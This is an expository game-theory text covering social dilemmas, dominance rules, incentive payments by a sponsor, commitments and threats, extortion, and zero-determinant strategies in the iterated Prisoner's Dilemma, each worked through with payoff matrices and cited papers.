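When each of *n* agents keeps a share of 1/*n*, everyone gets the average payoff. Willis and colleagues define a *strict social dilemma* as a game in which each agent always gains by defecting, each defection always lowers the total payoff, and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. In such a game, cooperating is always dominant once payoffs are common, so the level is never below 1/*n*. The version in which a lone defector gets 8 isn't a strict social dilemma, because the first defection raises the total from 6 to 8.

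In larger groups, it can matter who shares payoffs with whom. Willis and colleagues compare two games with three agents. In both, defecting gains an agent 1, while cooperating gives the others 3 in total. In one game, the other two get 1.5 each. In the other, the agents form a circle and the whole 3 goes to the next agent. If everyone shares equally with everyone else, each agent can keep at most 60% of its payoff in either game. In the circle, however, each agent needs to share only with the agent whose cooperation benefits it, and can keep 75%.

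This difference grows with the size of the group. If cooperating still gives the others 3 in total, divided equally among them, agents who share equally can keep at most 3/(*n* + 2), which is 25% for ten agents, while each agent in a circle of ten can still keep 75%. Willis and colleagues call the best level that any pattern of sharing can achieve the *general self-interest level* and compute it with a linear programme.

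An older measure, from *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011), adds a multiple *α* of the total payoff to each agent's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest *α* at which some equilibrium has the highest total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector would get 5 + 5*α*, compared with 3 + 6*α* for mutual cooperation, so the level is 2. At that level, each agent weights its own payoff and the other agent's in a ratio of 3 to 2, which is *w* = 0.4 again. The two measures differ for games like Hi-lo. Its selfishness level is 0 because the best outcome is already an equilibrium, but no amount of sharing makes picking high dominant.

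### Actions that are dominated for everyone

Contracts and mutual concern change the payoffs. One can instead keep the payoffs and weaken the rule. Call an action *a* *dominated for everyone* when

there is a *σ* such that, for every agent *j* and every *c*, *u*ⱼ(*σ*, *c*) > *u*ⱼ(*a*, *c*).

One alternative must therefore be better for every agent, whatever the others do. This includes the agent that is choosing, so an action dominated for everyone is always strictly dominated. With common payoffs, the reverse is also true, because all the *u*ⱼ are the same function *u* and the condition reduces to *u*(*σ*, *c*) > *u*(*a*, *c*) for every *c*, which is the definition of strict dominance.

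In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is strictly dominated but not dominated for everyone, because an agent that switches from cooperating to defecting lowers the other agent's payoff, from 3 to 0 if the other cooperates and from 5 to 1 if the other defects. Defecting only some of the time reduces these losses but doesn't remove them. An agent that avoids only actions that are dominated for everyone may therefore cooperate, including with a copy of itself. It may also defect, since nothing dominates defecting.

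If each agent also had a third action, wrecking, which has the same effect as defecting except that both agents lose 1 more, the weaker rule would exclude it. Whatever the other agent does, an agent that switches from wrecking to defecting makes both better off. If both wreck, each gets −1. If one switches to defecting, each gets 0, and if the other then switches too, each gets 1. The chain of replacements works again because every switch helps both agents, but it stops at mutual defection.

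Replacing an action that is dominated for everyone with the alternative that dominates it raises every agent's expected payoff. If that alternative is a single action, no Pareto optimal outcome can contain the dominated one. If it is a mixture of actions, a Pareto optimal outcome can still contain the dominated action. Suppose one agent chooses for two, and its actions give them payoffs of (1, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 3). A coin toss between the last two gives each agent 1.5 on average, so the first action is dominated for everyone. But its outcome is Pareto optimal among the three definite outcomes, because each of the others gives one agent 0. It stops being Pareto optimal only if the coin toss itself counts as an outcome.

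The condition has no established name. The nearest published idea is in a short working paper, *Cross Dominance* (Kudo, 2025). Action A *cross-dominates* B when A weakly dominates B for the agent choosing and is never worse for the other agent. If A is strictly better for the agent choosing, Kudo calls this strict-cross dominance. "Dominated for everyone" is stronger than strict-cross dominance because the others must gain too, though it also covers mixed alternatives and more than two agents. Kudo describes the justification as "elimination by shared interest" and notes that work on elimination had no name for it.

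Kudo's version sometimes removes actions that aren't strictly dominated, as in this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 5 | 0, 4.5 |
| B | 1, 2 | 0, 4 |

Both A-Left and B-Right are equilibria. B isn't strictly dominated, because Row gets 0 from either action if Column plays Right. But A is never worse than B for Row and always better for Column, so Kudo argues that Column shouldn't expect B and should play Left. This is plausible, but it requires more of Row than avoiding strictly dominated actions does, because if Row is certain that Column will play Right, Row's own payoffs give it no reason to prefer A.

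Kudo leaves open whether the order of elimination matters under cross dominance. The order doesn't matter for actions that are dominated for everyone in a finite game, for the same reasons it doesn't matter under strict dominance.

### Is the weaker rule enough?

The weaker rule is easy for a group to accept. If one agent follows it, everyone gains whatever the others do, so no agent needs assurance that the others will follow it. The rule also lets agents reach outcomes that strict dominance excludes. In the Traveler's Dilemma, for instance, choosing 7 is strictly dominated but not dominated for everyone, because an agent that switches from 7 to a lower number hurts another agent that has chosen 7.

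However, the weaker rule is far too permissive to be a complete standard for rational choice. In a zero-sum game, whatever helps one agent hurts the other, so no action is dominated for everyone. If the fugitive would certainly drown trying to swim the river, the fugitive should use a bridge. But the pursuer would be pleased to see the fugitive drown, so the rule doesn't forbid swimming. In a larger group, a single agent that enjoys seeing the others do badly can have the same effect.

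If an agent's choice is independent of the others', the weaker rule also gives it no reason to accept the loss from a strictly dominated action. The rule therefore works better as a minimum for agents that have some other reason to depart from strict dominance, such as a link between their choices. Even then it is open to dispute, because punishments often hurt both sides. An agent also has to know everyone's payoffs to apply it, while strict dominance requires only its own.

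A stronger rule could require cooperation instead of just permitting it. In *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games*, Hargreaves Heap and Ismail (2021) have agents pursue their own payoffs without making anyone worse off than in a reference outcome. The agents take turns so that responsibility for a joint outcome can be assigned. Starting from the reference outcome, an agent can propose to stay, change its own action, or pass. An outcome takes effect when two agents propose to stay there, and no agent may propose to stay at an outcome that harms another.

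If the reference outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, Row can safely switch to cooperating. Column would then like to keep defecting and get 5, but the rule forbids this because Row would get 0 instead of 1. Column can still switch to cooperating, and both agents can then choose to stay there. Agents that look ahead therefore reach mutual cooperation.

Hargreaves Heap and Ismail prove that this procedure always leads to a Pareto optimal outcome, and that every Pareto optimal outcome can result from some reference point. The second result is also a weakness. If Row defects and Column cooperates at the reference point, every other outcome would harm Row, so Row keeps 5 and Column keeps 0. The procedure also lets agents revise their actions before any outcome takes effect, which agents in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma can't do.

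### Paying agents to cooperate

An outsider can also promise payments that change which actions are dominated. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies a sponsor who can promise payments that depend on what the agents do, but can't change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone. The sponsor assumes only that agents avoid dominated actions, including weakly dominated ones. A *k-implementation* is a set of promises that leaves only desired outcomes undominated and costs the sponsor at most *k*.

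Some promises cost nothing. In one example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it uses the fast one alone and 4 if it uses the slow one alone, but sharing a provider halves these payoffs. The sponsor wants the agents to choose different providers, so it promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast one, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one:

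| | Second agent picks fast | Second agent picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| First agent picks fast | 3 + 10, 3 | 6, 4 |
| First agent picks slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + 10 |

Fast is now strictly dominant for the first agent (13 to 4, and 6 to 2), and slow is strictly dominant for the second (4 to 3, and 12 to 6). The agents therefore choose different providers, and the sponsor never has to pay.

The same trick solves Hi-lo. The sponsor can promise to pay each agent 2 for picking high when the other picks low. Picking high then gives an agent 10 instead of 0 if the other picks high, and 2 instead of 1 if the other picks low. Both agents therefore pick high, and the sponsor again pays nothing.

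In general, the sponsor pays only for the outcome that actually occurs, so it can promise as much as necessary for all the others. At the target outcome *z*, it has to make up for whatever each agent could gain by deviating alone. For a finite game in which every agent has at least two actions, the lowest cost is therefore

*k*(*z*) = Σᵢ maxₓ [*u*ᵢ(*x*, *z*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*z*)],

where *x* is any action of agent *i* and *z*₋ᵢ is what the others do at *z*. This is zero exactly when *z* is a Nash equilibrium.

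Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't an equilibrium, and each agent could gain 2 by defecting alone, so achieving it costs a sponsor 2 + 2 = 4. The sponsor can do this by promising each agent 2 for cooperating, whatever the other does. Cooperating then gives 5 if the other cooperates, the same as defecting, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects, so it weakly dominates defecting. To make it strictly dominant, the sponsor has to pay slightly more than 4 in total. The agents' combined payoff from the game itself rises from 2 to 6, a gain equal to the original payment of 4. A sharing contract between the agents would achieve the same outcome without outside money.

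The agents must believe that the sponsor will pay, even if it never has to, and the sponsor must be able to see what they do. If the target is a mixed strategy, the sponsor can't confirm it by seeing a single action, because that doesn't reveal the probabilities behind it. Monderer and Tennenholtz note that an administrator who runs programs submitted by users could check the probabilities by reading the code. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) applies the method to transport operators, with payments that make the desired action each operator's best choice whatever the other does.

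The cost formula applies to a single target outcome. A sponsor that would accept any of several outcomes also has to decide which desired action should dominate each unwanted one. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022) prove in *Game Implementation* that finding the cheapest promises is then NP-hard, even with two agents and even if the sponsor only wants to know whether it can avoid paying anything.

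Agents can also make such promises to each other, as in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024). An agent gains from this if its payoff rises by more than it pays. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row would have to pay Column at least 2 to secure mutual cooperation, leaving itself at most 1, which is no better than mutual defection. Row does better by defecting and paying Column to cooperate. Suppose Row promises Column 1.1 for cooperating if Row defects, and 2.1 for cooperating if Row cooperates. Cooperating is now strictly dominant for Column, and defecting is still strictly dominant for Row. Row ends up with 3.9 and Column with 1.1, so both do better than under mutual defection, but Row gets nearly all of the gain.

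## Why commitments and threats use dominated actions

A promise of payment changes what another agent does only if that agent believes it. An agent can also influence others without paying anyone, by making a *commitment*, which is a plan that it fixes in advance, tells the others about, and can't or won't revise. Sometimes the best action to commit to is strictly dominated.

### Committing to a worse action

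Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used the following game in a 2006 paper on computing the best commitment. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower picks Left | Follower picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader picks Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up gives the leader 1 more than Down in both columns. If the agents choose at the same time, the leader picks Up, the follower foresees this and picks Left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader can instead commit to Down before the follower chooses, the follower picks Right, which gives it 1 rather than 0, and the leader gets 3. The follower gets 1 in both cases, so the commitment helps the leader without hurting the follower.

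The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If it commits to playing Down with probability *d*, the follower prefers Right whenever *d* is above 1/2, and the leader's expected payoff is then 4 − *d*, or 3.49 at *d* = 0.51. At exactly 1/2 the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in its favour. This commitment lowers the follower's expected payoff from 1 to about 0.5.

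*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that committing to a mixture differs from choosing at random which action to commit to. With a mixture, the follower must know the probabilities but not see the result of the draw before choosing. If the leader tossed a fair coin and the follower saw how it landed, the follower would answer Up with Left and Down with Right. The leader would then average 2.5, less than it gets by committing to Down.

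A computer can find the best mixture quickly. For each of the follower's actions, a linear programme finds the leader's best mixture that makes that action a best response. Right is a best response when *d* is at least 1/2, which gives the leader at most 3.5. Left is a best response when *d* is at most 1/2, which gives the leader 2 − *d*, so at most 2. The leader takes the better result, 3.5.

In two-agent zero-sum games, committing to a strictly dominated action never helps, so the fugitive at the river can't gain anything by announcing a plan to swim. The follower answers a mixed strategy with whatever is worst for the leader. Moving probability from a dominated action to the alternative that dominates it raises the leader's payoff against every follower action, so it also raises the lowest payoff.

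### Why this does not refute dominance

The argument for giving a dominated action zero probability assumed that the agent's choice doesn't change what the others do. A leader's commitment does change it. When the leader decides what to commit to, the follower still has a whole plan to choose, and the columns are those plans:

| Follower's plan | Leader's payoff from committing to Up | Leader's payoff from committing to Down |
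|---|---|---|
| Always Left | 2 | 1 |
| Always Right | 4 | 3 |
| Left after Up, Right after Down | 2 | 3 |
| Right after Up, Left after Down | 4 | 1 |

Committing to Up doesn't dominate committing to Down, because Down is better against the follower's third plan. The leader should expect that plan because it gives the follower 1 after either commitment and weakly dominates each of the other plans.

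Down is still the worse action after the follower picks Right, because the leader could get 4 by switching to Up. Conitzer notes that the leader therefore can't just say it will play Down. The follower knows the leader would gain 1 by switching, so it ignores the statement and picks Left.

A leader that has committed also needs the follower to believe it. Suppose that with probability *b* the follower believes the commitment, and otherwise it picks Left. The leader then expects 3*b* + (1 − *b*) = 1 + 2*b*. This is more than the 2 it would get without committing only if *b* is above 1/2.

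*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) gives a similar game in which the leader's commitment makes the follower worse off. Without commitments, the leader gets 1 and the follower gets 3. If the leader commits to its dominated action, it gets 2 and the follower gets 1. The follower would therefore like to commit first to the action it prefers. If both commit without knowing about the other's commitment, both get 0.

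### A threat

The same reasoning explains how an agent can gain by threatening to do something that would hurt itself. An extorter demands a payment of 2 from a victim. Punishing the victim would cost the victim 5 and the extorter 1. The extorter's payoff comes first:

| | Victim refuses | Victim pays |
|---|---|---|
| Extorter doesn't punish | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Extorter punishes | −1, −5 | 1, −7 |

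Punishing is strictly dominated for the extorter, with a margin of 1, and paying is strictly dominated for the victim, with a margin of 2. If both choose at the same time, the victim refuses, the extorter doesn't punish, and each gets 0.

Now let the extorter see the victim's choice before it acts. It has four plans:

| Extorter's plan | If the victim refuses | If the victim pays | Victim's best response |
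|---|---|---|---|
| Never punish | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | Refuse |
| Punish only if refused | −1, −5 | 2, −2 | Pay |
| Always punish | −1, −5 | 1, −7 | Refuse |
| Punish only if paid | 0, 0 | 1, −7 | Refuse |

The second plan is the threat. If the victim knows that the extorter will follow it, the victim loses 2 by paying and 5 by refusing, and so pays. The extorter gets 2 without having to punish the victim.

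As a whole plan, the threat is only weakly dominated, because never punishing gives the extorter the same payoff if the victim pays and 1 more if the victim refuses. Punishing is strictly dominated once the victim has refused, but that situation doesn't arise if the threat works.

A threat has to be conditional, unlike the leader's commitment to Down. Committing to punish the victim no matter what it does would achieve nothing, because the victim would lose 5 either way and might as well keep the 2. The economist Thomas Schelling, author of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), distinguished ordinary commitments, which fix what an agent does, from threats, which fix how it responds.

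Schelling (1980) also explains why threats so often involve dominated actions. In his sense, a threat is a declaration that one will do something one would clearly prefer not to do when the time comes. A landowner who tells trespassers that she will call the police is giving a *warning* if she would want to call them anyway. The trespassers learn something true about her preferences, and she needs no commitment. If she would rather not call the police, she is making a threat and needs a commitment.

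A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the extorter more than the victim. Schelling's example is a driver who threatens to smash their new car into someone's old one, which can succeed if the other driver believes it. If punishing lowered the extorter's payoff by 50 instead of 1, a victim certain of the punishment would still pay.

### How likely the punishment has to be

The extorter's threat can work even if punishment is uncertain. If the extorter punishes a refusal with probability *p*, the victim loses 5*p* on average by refusing, and so pays when *p* is above 2/5. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an article on how threats work, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice demands $1,000 from Bob. For $500, she can press a button that destroys all his money. If Bob cares only about his average wealth, he will pay if the chance that she would press it after a refusal is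 above 10%.

These figures assume that victims who pay are never punished. If the extorter punishes them with probability *r*, a victim who pays expects to lose 2 + 5*r*, and so pays only if *p* − *r* is above 40%. An extorter that punished three quarters of the victims who paid would get nothing, even if it punished every victim who refused. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, makes the same point about threats between countries, whose force depends on how much more likely punishment is after defiance than after compliance.

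Schelling gives a reason to prefer a smaller chance of punishment. A threat can fail because the victim misunderstands it, cannot pay, or has unusual preferences. Suppose there is a probability *f* that the victim will refuse regardless. Using a punishment probability *p* just high enough to persuade the others, the extorter expects

2(1 − *f*) − *fp*.

If punishment is certain, the threat has a positive average gain only when *f* is below 2/3. If the probability of punishment, *p*, is barely above 40%, the gain is positive up to *f* = 5/6. At *f* = 0.7, for example, threatening certain punishment loses 0.1 on average, while threatening a 40% chance of punishment gains 0.32.

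The calculation assumes that every victim who can be persuaded has the same threshold. If some need a higher chance of punishment than others, a smaller threat also fails more often, and the extorter has to weigh the two effects.

Someone who makes a promise bears a loss when it succeeds, while someone who makes a threat bears a loss when it fails. Anyone who promises a larger reward than necessary therefore has to provide it, but threatening a larger punishment than necessary does the threatener no harm if the other side gives in.

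### Making a threat credible

Once the victim has refused, punishing lowers the extorter's payoff by 1 and can't get it the payment. A victim that expects the extorter not to punish for this reason will refuse.

Nash equilibrium alone doesn't capture this objection, because the threat and the victim's decision to pay are a Nash equilibrium. The victim can't gain by refusing, and since the victim pays, the extorter can't gain by dropping the threat. According to Econlib, Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter test, *subgame perfection*, in 1965. It requires the agents' plans to be best responses to each other from every point where a new game could begin, including points that play never reaches. One such point is just after a refusal, where the extorter gets 0 by doing nothing and −1 by punishing, so the threat fails the test. In the only equilibrium that passes, the victim refuses and the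 extorter never punishes. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Selten calls such threats empty, because the agent making them has no interest in carrying them out.

Selten's test assumes that the extorter is free to decide again after a refusal. Schelling asked how an agent could give up that freedom. Myerson (2009) writes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that Selten credited Schelling with showing how much depends on whether agents can commit.

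A driver who speeds up until she can't stop leaves it to the other driver to avoid the crash. An extorter can sign a contract with a third party, hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat, or stake its reputation. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four techniques: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational.

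Suppose the extorter deposits money with a third party and forfeits an amount *F* if it fails to punish a refusal. After a refusal, it gets −1 by punishing and −*F* by not punishing. If *F* is above 1, punishing is its best action, and the threat passes Selten's test. The deposit costs the extorter nothing if the victim pays or if the extorter punishes a refusal.

An extorter that punishes a refusal doesn't break the rule against dominated actions if the forfeit has changed its payoffs. The driver who can't stop doesn't break it either, since she no longer has an alternative. But an extorter committed only by its own resolve still has its old payoffs and options. If its victim refuses, it has to take a strictly dominated action or abandon its plan.

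Schelling suggests dividing a large threat into smaller ones. A donor's threat to end all aid to a country may not be believable, since carrying it out would hurt both sides. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse of funds is more believable. The first cuts do little harm and show the recipient that more will follow. Punishing is then worthwhile because it affects later decisions, which don't exist in a single-round game.

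### Threats without a binding commitment

Shavell and Spier's *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (2002) studies an extorter that can't commit to punishing a refusal or to holding back once it is paid. The extorter can carry out its threat only once. If doing so would leave it worse off, the victim pays nothing, as in Selten's analysis.

If carrying out the threat would benefit the extorter, the victim has to worry that the extorter will do it even after being paid. Suppose a blackmailer could sell embarrassing photographs to a newspaper. The threat to sell them after a refusal is credible, but the blackmailer would also gain by selling them after being paid. Shavell and Spier find that when the number of periods is finite, the victim pays nothing and the blackmailer carries out the threat. A payment in the last period would be pointless because the blackmailer would have no later payment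 to wait for, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier period. If the situation has no fixed end, the victim may keep paying a little at a time forever, and the expectation of more money keeps the blackmailer from selling.

If punishing others would leave a player much worse off, its threat to punish is therefore harder to believe, but its promise to leave them alone if they comply is easier to believe. Myerson sees this in relations between countries. A weak country may struggle to convince others that it will fight, because fighting would be so dangerous for it, while a very powerful one may struggle more to convince them that it will leave them alone if they comply.

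### Extortion as a series of optimal commitments

Harrenstein and colleagues treat plans such as "punish only if refused" as commitments that agents make one after another. Each agent can make its action depend on the actions of those who commit later. They call a set of commitments an *extortion* if each agent's commitment is the best it can make, given the earlier commitments and how the later agents will respond.

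For two agents, Harrenstein and colleagues give a simple method for finding the first agent's best plan:

1. Pick the outcome the first agent likes most, and have the plan respond in the way that produces it if the second agent plays its part.
2. For every other action the second agent could take, have the plan respond in whatever way hurts the second agent most.
3. Check whether the second agent now does at least as well by playing its part as by doing anything else. If so, stop. If not, try the first agent's next-best outcome.

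In the threat game, the extorter most wants the victim to pay without being punished. Punishment hurts a refusing victim most, leaving it with −5 instead of −2. The victim therefore pays, and the method stops at once. If the victim can commit first, it commits to refusing, and the extorter's best reply is not to punish.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the method produces a plan that few people would call extortion in the ordinary sense. The first agent would most like to defect while the second cooperates, but no threat can make the second agent accept 0 when defecting always gives it at least 1. The first agent's next-best outcome is mutual cooperation, which it can secure with a plan to copy the second agent's action.

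Harrenstein and colleagues describe such a plan as one promise combined with a number of threats. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first agent lowers its own payoff by keeping its promise to cooperate, but not by carrying out its threat, since defecting against a defector is its best action anyway. In the threat game, the extorter has no reason to punish a victim that has paid, but punishing one that has refused lowers its payoff by 1.

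Conditional plans can also achieve more than unconditional ones, as in another of their games:

| | Column picks Left | Column picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row picks Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Left strictly dominates Right for Column. Column gets 2 by committing to Left, 1 by committing to Right, and at most 2.5 by committing to a mixture. But if Column commits to answering Top with Right and Bottom with Left, Row gets 0 from Top and 1 from Bottom, so Row picks Bottom and Column gets 3.

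When both agents can make such plans, the order in which they commit matters. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that in a game with two agents, committing first is never worse than committing second. With three agents, committing first can be worse. In one of their examples, two of the three agents have identical payoffs, and one of these two gets 1 if it commits first but 2 if it commits last and the other commits first.

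They also prove that every game has an extortion with a Pareto optimal outcome. If some other outcome is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, the agents can keep their threats and promise that outcome instead. Successful extortion in the threat game is Pareto optimal, since returning the money would make the extorter worse off. Pareto suboptimality therefore can't be what is wrong with extortion.

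### Extortion and trade

Hard bargaining also relies on commitments to dominated actions. Suppose a seller values a bicycle at $50, a buyer values it at $100, and the seller commits to rejecting any offer below $90. If the buyer offers $80, rejecting it costs the seller $30. Most people would still call this trade, even though the seller's plan, like the extorter's, includes an action that is worse for the seller at the time.

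To tell the two apart, one has to compare the outcomes with a *default*, which is what would have happened if nobody had made a threat or an offer. Extortion meets four conditions:

- The extorter likes the outcome in which the victim gives in better than any other.
- Giving in leaves the victim worse off than the default.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the extorter worse off than both the default and backing down.
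- Carrying out the threat leaves the victim worse off than the default.

The threat game meets all four if the default is that the victim keeps its money and the extorter leaves it alone. The victim would rather have had nothing to do with the extorter. The bicycle sale doesn't meet all four, because the buyer is where it started if the seller walks away, and is better off by $10 if it pays $90.

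The default isn't always clear from the payoffs alone. If a company threatens to close a factory unless the workers accept lower wages, the workers may take their current wages as the default, while the company may point to what it would pay if it were hiring today. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests taking the default to be what an agent would have done if it were just maximising its own payoff, but this classifies some accepted practices as extortion. For example, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency would count as extortion if a selfish person would otherwise walk past. According to the article, people accept such laws because they make the average person better off, whereas extortion in general makes most people worse off. That is a reason to treat the two differently, but it doesn't distinguish them by the structure of a single encounter.

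### When interests overlap

Agents with common payoffs can't extort each other. Extortion requires that the extorter be better off if the victim gives in than in the default outcome, and that the victim be worse off. This is impossible if both receive the same payoff in every outcome.

Commitments can still help agents with common payoffs coordinate. In Hi-lo, if one agent commits to picking high, the other knows to pick high too. But neither agent needs to commit to a strictly dominated action. If the first agent commits to its part in a best joint outcome, the second agent's best response gives both the highest possible payoff. Committing to a strictly dominated action always leads to a lower payoff, because such an action is never part of a best joint outcome.

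Between these cases, the gain from extortion shrinks gradually. Suppose each agent in the threat game gives weight *w* to the other's original payoff and 1 − *w* to its own. The payment is worth 2 − 4*w* to the extorter, and punishing reduces the extorter's payoff by 1 + 4*w*. If the extorter is certain to punish, the threat is worth making as long as the probability that the victim refuses anyway is below (2 − 4*w*)/3.

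| Weight on the other's payoff | Extorter's gain if the victim pays | Extorter's cost of punishing | Highest chance of refusal at which the threat pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0% |

At *w* = 0.5 the agents have common payoffs, and moving money from one to the other is worth nothing to either.

Even when both agents are purely selfish, punishing in the threat game is dominated for everyone. If the extorter switches from punishing to not punishing, it gains 1 and the victim gains 5, whether or not the victim has paid. An agent that never takes actions that are dominated for everyone can't carry out this threat. It could still commit to Down in the first game, because switching from Down to Up hurts a follower that has picked Right.

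How much the weaker rule excludes depends on whether the agent applies it to the whole matrix or to each situation in its plan. In the game where Column threatens to answer Top with Right, Right isn't dominated for everyone in the matrix, because Row gets 3 from Bottom and Right but only 1 from Bottom and Left. Once Row has picked Top, however, switching from Right to Left raises both payoffs from 0 to 2. The rule therefore excludes this threat only if the agent applies it to each situation. The agent would then also have to give up any fines and boycotts that hurt both sides, including many that most people approve of.

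### Extortion by promising a reward

An extorter can also gain without threatening to punish anyone. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the extorter tells one agent that, unless it pays a fee, the extorter will reward another agent for an action that happens to harm the first.

Suppose two partners own a shop, share its profits equally, and each care only about their own money. Each gets 6 if both work, 4 if only one works, and 1 if neither does. Working is strictly dominant, so both work. An outsider demands a fee of 1.5 from the first partner and commits to paying the second partner 2.5 to stay at home if the first refuses.

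| | First partner | Second partner | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| First partner pays the fee | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| First partner refuses | 4 | 6.5 | −2.5 |

If the first partner refuses to pay the fee, the second stays at home, because it gets 6.5 by staying and 6 by working. The first partner keeps working, because 4 is better than 1, but it loses 2. It therefore does better by paying the outsider any fee below 2. The reward has to be more than 2 to keep the second partner at home.

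The partners' profits are a common payoff, so no partner gains by harming the others, but an outsider can change that by privately rewarding one of them. The outsider uses promised payments as the sponsor does, but to bring about a worse outcome for the partners, and it too may get what it wants without paying anything.

Ramírez and colleagues derive two conditions for the scheme to work in a two-agent game. The reward has to be large enough to create a new equilibrium and remove the old one, and the new equilibrium has to be worse for the extorter's target. The highest fee the extorter can charge is the difference between the target's payoffs in the two equilibria. The analysis covers only games with a single equilibrium in definite actions, so it leaves out Hi-lo, where an agent couldn't be sure what it was paying to avoid. An outsider can't use the scheme in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because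 the only action it could reward is cooperating, and an agent is better off when its partner starts to cooperate.

Like the threat of punishment, the scheme needs a binding commitment, because after a refusal the outsider would rather keep its 2.5. Ramírez and colleagues suggest smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that make payments automatically, as one way for agents to bind themselves.

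The shop example meets all four conditions for extortion, with the situation before the outsider arrived as the default. But the outsider's costly action isn't dominated for everyone, because the second partner would lose 2.5 if the outsider kept its money. So an agent that avoided only actions dominated for everyone could still extort others this way.

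## Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

An extorter that meets its victim only once has to announce a threat and be believed. In a repeated game it doesn't need to announce one, because the victim can learn from experience that giving in raises its own payoff. Suppose two agents repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each wants the highest long-run average. Either can secure an average of at least 1 by always defecting. An agent's *surplus* is the amount by which its average exceeds 1.

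Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one agent can make its own surplus three times the other's, whatever the other does. ("Dominate" in the title means outscoring an opponent, which is different from strict dominance.) The extorter needs to remember only the last round:

| Last round | Extorter's payoff | Victim's payoff | Probability that the extorter cooperates next |
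|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the victim always cooperates, the extorter switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 4/26 and back again with probability 7/26. In the long run it makes both switches equally often, so it cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. Its average payoff is 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, about 3.73, and the victim's is 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, about 1.91. The surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11, a ratio of 3.

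### Why the ratio holds against every plan

All four probabilities come from one formula. Let *x* be the extorter's payoff in a round and *y* the victim's. Start from 1 if the extorter has just cooperated and from 0 if it has just defected, and add

[(*x* − 1) − 3(*y* − 1)]/26.

After mutual cooperation, for example, the formula gives 1 + (2 − 6)/26 = 11/13. The rest of the proof is addition:

1. Let *cₙ* be the probability that the extorter cooperates in round *n*. By the formula, the expected value of [(*x* − 1) − 3(*y* − 1)]/26 in round *n* is *cₙ*₊₁ − *cₙ*.
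2. Add this up over *N* rounds. Every probability cancels except the last and the first, which leaves *c*_N+1 − *c*₁. This lies between −1 and 1.
3. The expected total of (*x* − 1) − 3(*y* − 1) over *N* rounds therefore lies between −26 and 26, and its average lies within 26/*N* of zero. After 1,000 rounds, the extorter's expected surplus is within 0.026 of three times the victim's.

The proof assumes nothing about how the victim chooses, so a victim gains nothing from a longer memory or from changing its behaviour quickly. Press and Dyson called such plans *zero-determinant strategies* because their own proof sets the determinant of a matrix to zero. The argument by addition follows *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012). *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) uses this argument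 to derive a bound that holds after any number of rounds, even if the players' average payoffs never converge.

Replacing 26 with a smaller number tightens the limit. For a ratio of 3, the smallest possible number is 13, because anything smaller would make the probability of cooperating after being exploited negative. Using 13 gives probabilities of 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0.

An agent can enforce other relations in the same way. In Ueda's example, an agent cooperates with probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3 in the four cases, which holds the other agent's average at 2 whatever the other agent does. After any number of rounds n, the other agent's expected total is within 3 points of 2n. Press and Dyson show that an agent can fix the other's average anywhere from 1 to 3, but can't fix its own.

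### Why giving in is the victim's best response

Against the extorter with a ratio of 3, different victims end up with these long-run averages:

| Victim's plan | Extorter's average | Victim's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Toss a fair coin every round | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Copy the extorter's last action | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

The copying plan, *tit-for-tat*, always keeps the two players' average payoffs equal in the long run. Their surpluses are then equal too, and equal surpluses can be in the ratio 3 to 1 only if both are zero.

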